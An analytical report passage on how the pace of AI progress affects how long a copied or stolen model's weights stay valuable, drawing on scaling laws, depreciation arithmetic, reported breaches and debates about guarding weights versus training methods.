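# How slower AI progress affects the lasting value of one model's weights

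## What model weights are and how their value can be measured

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes in text, puts it through a very long series of multiplications and additions that use the weights, and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out close to random, so the model produces gibberish until training changes them to hold what it has learned. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. A copy of the file stays the same while companies go on building better models.

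A common view is that such a copy stays worth having for longer when AI progress is slow, because the best models take longer to pull ahead of it. Some people reply that the ability to train successors matters more than any one file, or that the cost of running models comes to matter more than having the weights. Others expect slower progress to let everyone else catch up, which would leave the copy with little to offer. To judge between these positions, we first need to define some terms and decide what "value" means.

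In this report, a fixed model is one set of weights as it stood on a given day, with no further training. The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given time, released or not. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, uses the word slightly differently in its study of how to secure weights, defining a frontier model as one that matched or exceeded the best models when its developer built it. Under that definition a model never stops being a frontier model, but in this report it can, and much of the report is about how quickly that happens.

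### Making, copying and running a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in very large amounts of data. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Post-training is all the training that follows, including training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to favour the kind that succeeded.

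After training, the weights stay fixed and people use the model. The computation needed to run it is called inference compute. Users have some control over the amount, because they can let a model work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which uses more compute and often gives a better result.

Training a model costs far more than each use of it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of processor-years to train. The resulting file runs to terabytes but fits on consumer hard drives. RAND estimates that using a model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. (It converts this to $0.0065 per word, but must mean per thousand words.) At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion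 tokens of use.

Someone who holds the weights still needs compute for inference and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training begins, which the holder might work out from the weights themselves. RAND names only these two requirements because it is asking whether misuse is feasible at all. Steady use takes more. The largest models need several processors working together, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) point out in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, so the holder also needs electricity, software that spreads the model across the chips, and engineers to keep it running. This is a modest expense for one person with a list of questions, but a government that wants a hundred thousand copies working day and night needs a data centre. The developer pays for training once, while the running costs grow with every token.

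That is presumably why RAND's researchers have also hedged the point. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues as writing that "in some (though not all) cases" the weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost.

### How prediction error falls with training compute

Pretraining follows a fairly regular pattern, and a formula for it will be useful later. Gundlach and colleagues, who take the coefficients from earlier studies of how models scale, write it as

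L = 1070 C^(-0.155) + 1.7

L is the model's prediction error, usually called the loss. To compute it, researchers run the model over test text, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.8 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 17%.

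C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The 1.7 is a floor because people can continue most sentences in several reasonable ways, so some error remains however large the model. Training can remove the rest of the error, which is 1070 C^(-0.155). The 1070 sets the scale of this removable error, and the exponent sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute leaves 70% of it in place, and halving it takes almost ninety times the compute. The formula gives a loss of 1.90 at 10^24 operations, 1.84 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26. The second tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by 0.04, compared with 0.06 for the first, even though it adds ten times as much compute.

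Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute because they get more learning out of each operation. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for this effect, so that models from different years can be compared. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and that better algorithms multiply the effect of that computation by 2.8. Under these assumptions, a fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before.

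The practical effect of a small difference in loss is not well understood. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls, but they allow that some appear abruptly. They also show that small differences can grow over long tasks. For a task in which every step must be right, they take the chance of success to be the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets 95% of steps right would then complete a twenty-step task 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that gets 90% right.

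The formula is also limited to describing how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusions hold for models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves, and developers now do much of their post-training in these ways. For this reason, we have to separate two things that people often conflate when they say that AI is slowing down.

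A pretraining slowdown means that each further increase in pretraining brings smaller gains. The formula already accounts for some of this. A capability slowdown means that the best models improve more slowly, whatever the source of the improvement, and a pretraining slowdown doesn't necessarily cause one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including extra inference compute, though larger pretraining runs also continue to help. How fast a fixed model falls behind depends on the capability slowdown, because a rival can overtake it through post-training alone. Researchers dispute whether capability has slowed since 2024, and Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a sharp acceleration all plausible between now and 2030.

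### Three measures of a fixed model's value

A digital camera bought in 2008 takes the same photographs today as it did then. Within a few years, manufacturers were selling much better cameras, so it fell further behind the best on the market. This made little difference to the owner at first, because their only alternative was a phone that took blurry pictures. Once the owner got a new phone that took equally good pictures, the camera added nothing for them, though it would still have been useful to a relative without a smartphone.

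The value of a model's weights can be measured in three ways. Let A be what the fixed model can do, F what the best model in the world can do, and S what the best alternative available to its holder can do. The first measure is A itself, which stays constant as long as the holder runs the model with the same tools and inference compute. Better software around the model can raise A somewhat without changing the weights. The second measure is F − A, how far the model lies behind the frontier. The third is A − S, how far it exceeds the holder's best alternative.

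The second and third measures are lengths of time. Time near the frontier is how long F − A stays within some stated distance. The distance has to be stated because a model can be out of date for one purpose and adequate for another. Researchers often put A and F on one scale using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Time ahead of substitutes is how long A stays above S. If F grows more slowly, time near the frontier gets longer by definition. Time ahead of substitutes gets longer only if S also grows more slowly, and S can keep rising even when F does not.

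S also depends on who holds the weights, more than the camera example suggests. For anyone with chips, S is at least the level of the best open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. For a company that owns a frontier model, S is F, and a competitor's older model adds no ability, though the company might still learn something from it about the competitor's methods. For ordinary work, a better model that the holder can pay to use over the internet also counts as a substitute. But its developer can monitor customers and refuse them, whereas RAND stresses that a person with the weights can abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. The better model is therefore not a substitute for purposes its developer would block, and S is lower for those purposes.

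A related measure is replacement cost, the cost of training a model today that is as good as the fixed one. At the 3.9-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a model that cost $78 million would cost about $20 million to match after one year and $5 million after two. Someone who doesn't know the improved methods would pay more, and some of those methods are algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished ways to train or run models better.

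### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, not counting leaks such as the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. The closest thing to one since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses.

After the first break-in, Fireworks AI found no evidence that anyone had reached models or training data, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 9 November, it said the breach had in fact affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint from Bloomberg. In the second break-in, on 24 October, intruders reached the company's development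 machines. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". Only the Russian business publication Инк lists model weights by name.

An incomplete model is still a set of weights, so outsiders probably gained access to some weights. But "affected" is vague and does not establish that anyone copied the files out. None of these accounts mentions a frontier model. Based on the public record to mid-November 2026, the finding of Bengio and colleagues still holds for frontier models.

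Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes two intrusions at AI developers and concludes that no model was within reach in either. In July, outside researchers entered OpenAI's internal code repository. In October, Cathedral, a security start-up, got into business systems at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in less than 12 hours. Anthropic says that nobody reached its code or its weights. This is reassuring about the weights but less so about algorithmic secrets, which a code repository is likely to contain.

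News reports also use the word "theft" for two practices that don't involve copying the weights. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs to gain some of that model's ability. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US security agencies said in September 2026 that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The other is the use of stolen access keys to run models at someone else's expense. The owner can stop this by cancelling the key, but has no similar way to disable a copied weights file. In one case that Infobae describes, a stolen key was used to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours before the company that owned it stepped in.

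The number of recorded thefts is a lower bound, because a competent thief may leave no trace and a developer that discovers a theft has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

### Why RAND treats the weights as the asset to protect

RAND concentrated on weights for two reasons. The first is that a single file represents all the compute, training data, and improvements in method that went into the model. A rival with the file can reproduce the model without assembling all of that again.

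The second reason is that weights are easier to guard than the architecture or training data. An architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know and an engineer can memorize. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights are easier to guard because the file is so large and most people who use a model don't need to read the file itself. RAND adds that securing particular copies no longer serves a purpose once a developer has published the model.

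*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, restates the first reason more strongly, saying that an adversary who stole weights "could erase potentially years of technological advantage". But the thief would stay level for years only if the model remained useful that long, which can't be determined from the cost of training it.

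## Why slower progress would keep one model useful for longer

No published work appears to argue at length that slower progress would keep a copied model useful for longer. The argument below is built from its premises and does not come from any particular author. Its worked numbers are illustrations of how the quantities depend on one another.

The closest statement of the idea is a short exchange that Rodriguez and Harris published in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Rodriguez asked Nevo, whose team at RAND studied how to secure weights, whether the next generation of models would soon take away most of the value of a stolen one. Nevo said it depended on what the thief wanted. He thought the point relevant to competition between countries, but added that even there a thief might gain "years of advantage relative to where they would have been otherwise".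 For misuse he thought it made little difference, because people could still do something terrible with a stolen model after its developer had built a better one. (Nevo is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, so its similar warning about years of lost advantage is probably not an independent judgement.)

Nevo's answer involves both of the lifetimes that a slowdown might extend, time near the frontier and time ahead of substitutes.

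### Time near the frontier

Suppose someone copies a model on the day it becomes the best in the world, and can tolerate a certain gap before the copy no longer serves their purpose. Then

time near the frontier = tolerated gap / frontier's yearly gain

If a copy of a model remains useful until it falls 5 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it lasts 4 months when the frontier gains 15 points a year, 7.5 months when the frontier gains 8, and 15 months when the frontier gains 4.

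A given cut in the speed of progress extends a model's useful life more when progress is already slow. Slowing from 15 points a year to 11 adds about six weeks, while slowing from 8 to 4, also a 4-point cut, adds seven and a half months.

The effect is larger still for a thief, who can't use the model on the day of the theft. Suppose it takes three months to move the file, find enough chips and get the software working. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, the model stays close to the best for four months, so the thief gets one month of use. At 4 points a year, it stays close for fifteen months, so the thief gets twelve. Slowing progress by a factor of less than four therefore gives the thief twelve times as long with a model that is still close to the best.

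The formula assumes the frontier rises smoothly, but in practice it jumps when a developer finishes a new model. A copy might keep its position for months and then lose it in a day. The formula is therefore better for comparing rates of progress than for predicting when a particular model will fall behind.

The result also depends heavily on how large a gap the user can tolerate, and 5 points is an arbitrary choice. Someone who needs to beat an opponent's best model can tolerate almost no gap, so a model stays useful to them only briefly, even if progress is slow. The pace of progress hardly matters to people whose task the model already does well enough, because they can tolerate any gap. The claim applies best to people between these extremes, who would prefer a better model but can manage for a while with a slightly worse one.

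### From a longer life to a greater value

The AI services market offers some evidence that models lose value as others overtake them. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI made a gross profit (revenue minus the cost of inference compute) of about $2 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from August to December 2025. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. According to the paper, competition shortened GPT-5's time as the flagship, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed the base model within three months. The paper suggests treating frontier models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose owners must make their money before a competitor or successor makes the model obsolete.

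At the same rate of profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back the $5 billion. With a tolerated gap of 5 points, a model lasts four months if the frontier gains 15 points a year and ten months if it gains 6. So a slowdown from 15 points a year to 6 could, in principle, let a model break even instead of losing money.

This is only a rough guide to the value of a copy. The $2 billion covers everything OpenAI sold in the period, including older models, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge there is no clean way to decide how much research spending to attribute to GPT-5. They also think models can stay relevant for longer than GPT-5 did. More importantly, OpenAI's customers could easily switch to a competitor's better model. Someone who stole a model because no developer would sell them access cannot, and may keep using it long after other users have moved to better models.

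*Scrapyard AI* (2026) claims more broadly that frontier models often lose their usefulness before their owners have paid off the hardware that runs them. It calls every earlier GPT model "utterly obsolete" next to the GPT-5 series. That may fairly describe which models customers choose, but not what the older models can do.

To see how much a slower loss of usefulness adds in total, suppose a copy starts out providing benefits worth v per year, after running costs. These benefits shrink continuously at a rate d. The holder also discounts future benefits at a rate r, because people generally prefer to have something now than later. The benefits at time t, as valued today, then come at a yearly rate of v e^(-(r + d)t). Adding them up over all future time gives the total value of the copy:

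V = v / (r + d)

With a discount rate of 0.1 and d at 1.0, the copy provides 37% of its original yearly benefit after one year, and its total value is v/1.1, or 0.91v. If d is 0.5, the copy provides 61% after one year, and its total value is v/0.6, or 1.67v.

Halving the decay rate therefore raises the total value by about 83%. The value doesn't quite double because slower AI progress leaves the discount rate unchanged. Doubling it would require r + d to fall from 1.1 to 0.55, but halving d only lowers the sum to 0.6. If the discount rate were zero, the value would exactly double.

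A holder who discounts the future more heavily gains less from the same slowdown. At a discount rate of 0.5, halving d from 1.0 to 0.5 raises the value from 0.67v to 1.0v, an increase of only 50%. A high r can reflect impatience, but it can also include the yearly risk of losing the copy, for instance in a police seizure. A criminal group that expects to be caught within a year or two should therefore care less about the pace of AI progress than a government that expects to keep the file indefinitely.

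Each further halving of d raises the value by a smaller percentage. Reducing d from 0.5 to 0.25 raises it by 71%, to 2.86v. The most a slowdown could raise the value to is v/r, or 10v at a discount rate of 0.1. That would require zero decay, which means the frontier would have to stop advancing or the holder would have to stop caring about it.

All of this assumes that when the frontier moves half as fast, the copy's usefulness decays half as fast. That is true if each point of distance from the frontier removes the same share of the remaining usefulness. For example, a decay rate of 1.0 at 15 points a year means that each point removes about 6.5%. Real uses may behave differently. If a use depends only on what the copy can do, its decay rate is already zero, and a slowdown adds no value. Alternatively, the copy might be fully useful until it falls 5 points behind and worthless afterwards.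 Its total value is then v(1 - e^(-rT))/r, where T is its time near the frontier in years. With a discount rate of 0.1 again, this comes to 0.33v if the frontier gains 15 points a year and 1.18v if it gains 4. The value rises almost in proportion to the lifetime because all of it arrives so soon that discounting barely reduces it.

### How far pretraining alone can leave a model behind

So far, the speed of frontier progress has been an assumption. The pretraining formula gives a reason to expect one source of improvement to slow down even if developers keep increasing compute as fast as before.

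The removable error, 1070 C^(-0.155), is about 0.128 for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. Using 25 times as much compute, or 5 × 10^26 operations, reduces it to about 0.078, and another 25-fold increase reduces it to 0.047. Each 25-fold increase multiplies the removable error by 25^(-0.155), or about 0.61, so the gains shrink by the same factor, from 0.050 to 0.031 and then to 0.019 for a third increase.

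No matter how many steps follow, the gains can't total more than 0.128, because that was all the removable error. A copy of the original model can therefore never fall more than 0.128 behind through extra pretraining compute alone. The gap reaches 39% of this limit after the first 25-fold increase in compute and 63% after the second.

Gundlach and colleagues use a historical growth rate for training compute of five times a year, based on data from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, compute grows 25-fold every two years, and the copy would fall 0.050 behind in the first two years, another 0.031 in the next two and 0.019 in the two after that. If compute grew by only 2.5 times a year, the copy would take three and a half years to fall the first 0.050 behind.

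The formula also implies that a model copied later stays useful for longer. If the holder can tolerate falling 0.03 behind in prediction error, and compute keeps growing fivefold each year, a frontier model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would reach that gap after about 13 months. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 23 months, and one trained with 1.25 × 10^28 would take about four years. Eventually, a new model's removable error would be less than 0.03, and a copy of it would never become outdated on this measure. This is about the strongest case for the claim that can be made from pretraining alone.

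But a small difference in prediction error may not be a small difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues describe a test that measures how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, if the observer may be wrong 5% of the time. The number of tokens needed is about 2.65 divided by the gap. At a gap of 0.050, the observer needs about 53 tokens, or roughly forty words. At the limit of 0.128, it needs about 21. So although the gap is limited, an ideal observer could still tell the copy from the best model within a sentence or two.

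A model's average error can also hide important abilities. Only a small share of ordinary text involves elementary mathematics, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text well. Learning them might barely change the average error while making the model useful for a new set of tasks.

The paper's conclusion that weaker models converge on the best ones applies to someone who spends the same amount on training each year and benefits from cheaper chips and better algorithms every time. The gap between that person's latest model and the frontier eventually shrinks. A fixed model gets none of these improvements, so its gap keeps growing, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

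The calculation counts only raw pretraining compute, not better algorithms or post-training. If developers used 25 times as much compute over two years and algorithms kept improving at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, the copy would fall about 0.072 behind, compared with 0.050 from compute alone. RAND gives a rate close to this one in a separate report on algorithmic insights.

Algorithms that only make pretraining more efficient would bring the copy closer to the 0.128 limit but not past it. Post-training has no such limit, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things that people rarely or never write down. Two models with nearly the same prediction error could differ greatly in how well they write software if one had been trained on millions of programming tasks. So a pretraining slowdown would remove only one of the ways a copy falls behind.

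### Time ahead of substitutes

How long a model stays ahead of substitutes depends on what alternatives its holder has. The same issue comes up in arguments about how AI companies make money. In a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months and then lose its margins. He argued that "your margin is limited by how good the alternative is", so developers would have to keep making progress forever to stay profitable. Amodei agreed that a company that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. He didn't accept that profits require endless progress, because high costs of entry can limit an industry to a few firms, as in cloud computing, and because models differ in what they are good at.

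In 2025, Amodei described how a limit on scaling could help developers. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes him as saying that costs will keep rising until "the models can't get larger", after which AI will be a large and very profitable business. In Amodei's simplified example, a $100 million model earns $200 million the following year, but the company still loses money because it is already spending $1 billion on the next one. The profits appear when each new model stops costing so much more than the last. A slowdown could bring these profits and also keep the current model useful for longer, but the two benefits are separate. Dubach objects that open competitors could prevent the profits if they reached comparable performance six months later, since customers would then have little reason to pay a premium.

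A slower frontier alone wouldn't preserve a stolen copy's lead either. Suppose the copy is 10 ECI points above the best model that its holder could otherwise build or download. If the followers, meaning the other developers whose models or methods the holder could use, gain 15 points a year, they match the copy in eight months, however slow the frontier is. If they gain 5 points a year, they take 24 months.

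The table below compares the two lifetimes when the copy starts at the frontier, the holder can tolerate a gap of 5 points, and the followers start 10 points below. All the figures are illustrative.

| Frontier's yearly gain | Followers' yearly gain | Time near the frontier | Time ahead of substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 15 points | 4 months | 8 months |
| 15 points | 5 points | 4 months | 24 months |
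| 5 points | 15 points | 12 months | 8 months |
| 5 points | 5 points | 12 months | 24 months |

When the frontier moves quickly and the followers slowly, the copy is out of date within four months but remains better than the holder's alternatives for two years. Nevo had this kind of advantage in mind when he compared thieves' position with where they would have been without the theft. When the frontier moves slowly and the followers quickly, the copy stays close to the best model for a year, but the holder's alternatives match it after eight months.

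Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, makes a similar point about the price one government might pay another for stolen weights. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, he argues, the frontier weights add little. He sees more value in stealing a model that its developer hasn't yet released, if it speeds up AI research. In terms of the table, a small initial lead over substitutes means a short lifetime even if everyone improves slowly. At 5 points a year, followers would close a 2-point lead in less than five months.

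The case that slower progress keeps a model useful for longer is strongest where followers depend on the leader's advances, because a slowdown at the frontier then slows them too. Followers might copy the leader's published methods or distil its models. DSHR's Blog (2026) recounts that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, but adds that distillation reproduces only part of the original model.

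Followers could also depend only partly on the leader. Suppose that of their 15 points a year, 5 come from their own work and 10 from learning from the leader. If the frontier slows to a third of its former speed, and what they learn from it shrinks in proportion, they gain about 8.3 points a year and match the copy in a little over 14 months. That is about six months longer than if they were fully independent, and almost ten months shorter than if all their progress came from the leader.

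A slowdown may hold followers back even less than this suggests. They only have to match the copied model to make the copy redundant, and the leader has already shown that this is possible. If that model is on sale, they can keep learning from its outputs even if the leader never releases another. A slower frontier affects them only to the extent that they need something the leader has yet to produce, such as a cheaper training method or a better model to distil from. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) goes further and concludes that a plateau in training compute would stop stolen weights from becoming more valuable, since the cost of training an equivalent model would keep falling.

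The cause of the slowdown therefore matters as much as its size. A shortage of chips or training data could slow the leader and the followers together, and the copy would keep its place near the frontier and its lead over the alternatives. If only the leader slowed, the followers could keep improving by 15 points a year, and the copy's lead over them would still last just eight months.

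## Why the ability to train the next model may matter more than the file

The followers in these examples keep improving because they can train their own models. Someone who has only copied a file may not be able to. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe for training them would do little for China. With the recipe, a rival could build the next model and the one after that.

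### Why Aschenbrenner put methods first

Aschenbrenner was writing about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He wanted developers to protect both their weights and their algorithmic secrets. He thought the weights would become critical to protect once they amounted to AGI, but the secrets needed protection immediately, because developers were already working out the methods that AGI would require and could use them in every later training run.

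Aschenbrenner based his estimate of what American developers' secrets are worth on the pace of algorithmic progress. He put this at about half an order of magnitude a year, which means the same amount of computation achieves about 3.2 times as much each year (Gundlach and colleagues assume 2.8). At his rate, a two-year lead in methods is worth ten times the compute, and a four-year lead a hundred times. He concluded that the secrets could be worth as much as having a cluster (a group of chips that train a model together) 10 to 100 times larger. He thought US export controls on advanced chips raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, which one year of algorithmic progress would roughly cancel out.

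If a rival spends $1 billion on each training run, a method that makes training ten times as efficient gives every run the effect of a $10 billion one, so the rival gains $9 billion each time. GPT-4's weights would save the rival a single run, which reportedly cost $78 million, and that saving shrinks as GPT-4 becomes cheaper to match.

Aschenbrenner also expected developers to run short of training data soon, because scaling up pretraining takes more text as well as more compute. At this "data wall", a larger cluster would no longer produce a better model. To get past it, developers would need new methods, such as reinforcement learning or training on data written by models. A developer without such a method could not improve its models, however many chips it had.

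On Aschenbrenner's view, a pretraining slowdown mainly raises the value of the next training method. While extra compute still helps, a rival that lacks a method can make up for it by spending more. At the data wall, spending more no longer works, so the method becomes more valuable until someone else finds it. The current file also becomes more valuable for a while, because nobody can surpass it through pretraining. But its holder can't know how long that will last, and the developer that gets past the wall could release a much better model next.

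Later events support Aschenbrenner's estimate of how much a method can be worth. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model, which is trained by reinforcement learning to work through many steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that this kind of training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training would need $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, but a tenfold saving would put this one method at the lower end of Aschenbrenner's range.

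A few months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an approach similar to OpenAI's, along with its R1 model, as Miles Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from early 2025. Aschenbrenner had predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. If reasoning training was one of them, China had it sooner, possibly without stealing anything.

### Brundage's case for guarding the weights

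Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, was mainly answering people who think developers can't stop skilled state hackers, or can't do so without slowing research too much. His answer is also relevant to Aschenbrenner's ranking, because Brundage thinks the weights are the better thing to protect.

People can carry an algorithmic secret in their heads and pass it on in a sentence or two, and they often change employers. Like RAND, Brundage thinks weights are easier to guard than secrets because the file is so large and few people need it. A person who wrote down one number per second would need about 32,000 years to copy a trillion weights. (Brundage says hundreds of thousands of years, which would fit a model about ten times that size.) He suspects that protecting a large share of the secrets would cost too much, but thinks developers can secure their most capable weights. In his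 view, secrets are valuable only because they help people make better weights or use them better, and "it does matter who has the most capable weights".

Training methods can be harder to guard than weights and still be worth more, but how hard they are to guard affects their value. If methods spread within months, every serious developer soon has them, and they no longer give anyone an advantage. Developers then differ mostly in their chips, data and weights. If a company could keep its methods to itself for years, its weights would matter less by comparison.

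Aschenbrenner thought AI companies could protect their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He also pointed to trading firms, which protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But he thought AI companies were doing it very badly. One example he gave was the case of an engineer whom US prosecutors accused of stealing AI code from Google. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted the code into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to another account.

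DeepSeek followed OpenAI quickly, which supports Brundage's view. But this is only one case, and OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning was producing large gains. The advantage from a method that no outsider has heard of may last longer.

Brundage also asks whether a rival could ignore the weights and distil the model instead. He notes that nobody had conclusively shown that DeepSeek distilled o1, and that R1 did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks anyway. He suspects some attackers would still want the original weights, for example when the quality of the base model matters a lot. A base model is roughly the model after pretraining, and its quality matters most to someone who plans to train it further.

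### Whether post-training can keep an old base model current

A holder who trains a copied model further can improve it, instead of keeping a fixed model that falls behind the frontier. How far this works with an old base model is partly an empirical question.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), written before reasoning models existed, surveyed ways to improve a finished model. These included fine-tuning (a small amount of further training) to let it use a web browser, better prompts, software that organises its work into steps, and choosing the best of several answers. To compare these methods, the survey estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most methods it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Fine-tuning typically cost less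 than 1% as much as the original training.

At the historical growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, a fivefold gain equals one year of growth in training compute, and a twentyfold gain equals almost two. But the leading developer can usually apply the technique behind such a gain to its newer model, so the holder of an old model catches up only if the leader hasn't yet used the technique or benefits less from it. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they found that different techniques help with different tasks.

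OpenAI's models are a longer test of the idea. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. Kourabi and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, claim that for 18 months OpenAI's gains came entirely from post-training, including more reinforcement learning. If they are right, some of the world's best models at the end of 2025 were still built on a base model from the first half of 2024.

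OpenAI keeps the ancestry of its models secret, and outsiders disagree about it. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* infers it from each model's knowledge cutoff, which post-training probably can't change, and its price, which tends to reflect the model's size. The forecasting group's best guess is that o1 and the version of o3 announced in December 2024 came from GPT-4o, but that the o3 released in April 2025 came from GPT-4.1. Outsiders who disagree about whether o3 came from GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 could both be partly right if OpenAI made GPT-4.1 by training GPT-4o further. The group's guesses should also be treated with caution, because it leaned towards GPT-4.5 as the base for GPT-5. It thought GPT-4.5 was about five times as large as GPT-4o, but Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had chosen a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

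SemiAnalysis had made a narrower claim in November 2025. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, wrote that since GPT-4o, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that it then deployed broadly for a new frontier model. This allows for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did pretrain and release, and doesn't require later models to share GPT-4o's weights. Dylan Patel co-wrote both articles, so they aren't independent evidence. (He is not Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei.)

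The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* dates the end of this period to April 2026. That is consistent with the claim that the earlier GPT-5 models used an older base, but it doesn't establish which one. GPT-4o's base therefore supported OpenAI's leading models for just under two years at most. Kourabi and Patel themselves say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from larger pretraining runs during this time, and OpenAI eventually returned to pretraining.

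Post-training may also become harder to scale up. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that the company was still seeing clear gains after using ten times as much compute for both reinforcement learning and the model's reasoning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord doubts that developers can repeat such increases for long. Using OpenAI's benchmark data, he finds that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute. Developers could afford large increases at first because they were spending so little. If spending starts at the $2 million in Epoch AI's example, a hundredfold increase brings it to $200 million, as much as the original pretraining, and a 10,000-fold increase brings it to $20 billion.

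An online version of the paper, *How well does RL scale?*, adds that most of the improvement from the first base models to reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. So part of what post-training adds to an old file makes every use of it more expensive.

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, is a closer parallel to someone with a stolen file, because it improved weights that another developer had trained. It built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor first continued the pretraining with an emphasis on code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own product.

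The resulting model scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal benchmark, compared with 44.2 for the company's previous model, 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Cursor later used the same recipe on Kimi K2.5 again to make Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an outside firm's index of coding agents. Someone with another developer's weights can therefore get close to the frontier, at least in one field where computers can check much of the work.

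The Decoder cites a Cursor employee as saying that the base model, Kimi K2.5, accounted for only about a quarter of the pretraining. If he meant compute, Cursor's further training used about three times as much as the training of Kimi K2.5, far more than the 1% that Davidson and colleagues gave for fine-tuning.

Rush also reports that when Cursor reduced the model's pretraining loss, reinforcement learning gave better results. That suggests an old base will eventually hold its owner back, since a rival can apply the same post-training to a better one. AI Futures Project also considers the opposite possibility, that reinforcement learning may push every model towards a ceiling set by the quality of the tasks and grading. A better base would then gain less from reinforcement learning, and an old one would be less of a disadvantage. The group thinks there is too little evidence to decide.

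### What further training requires

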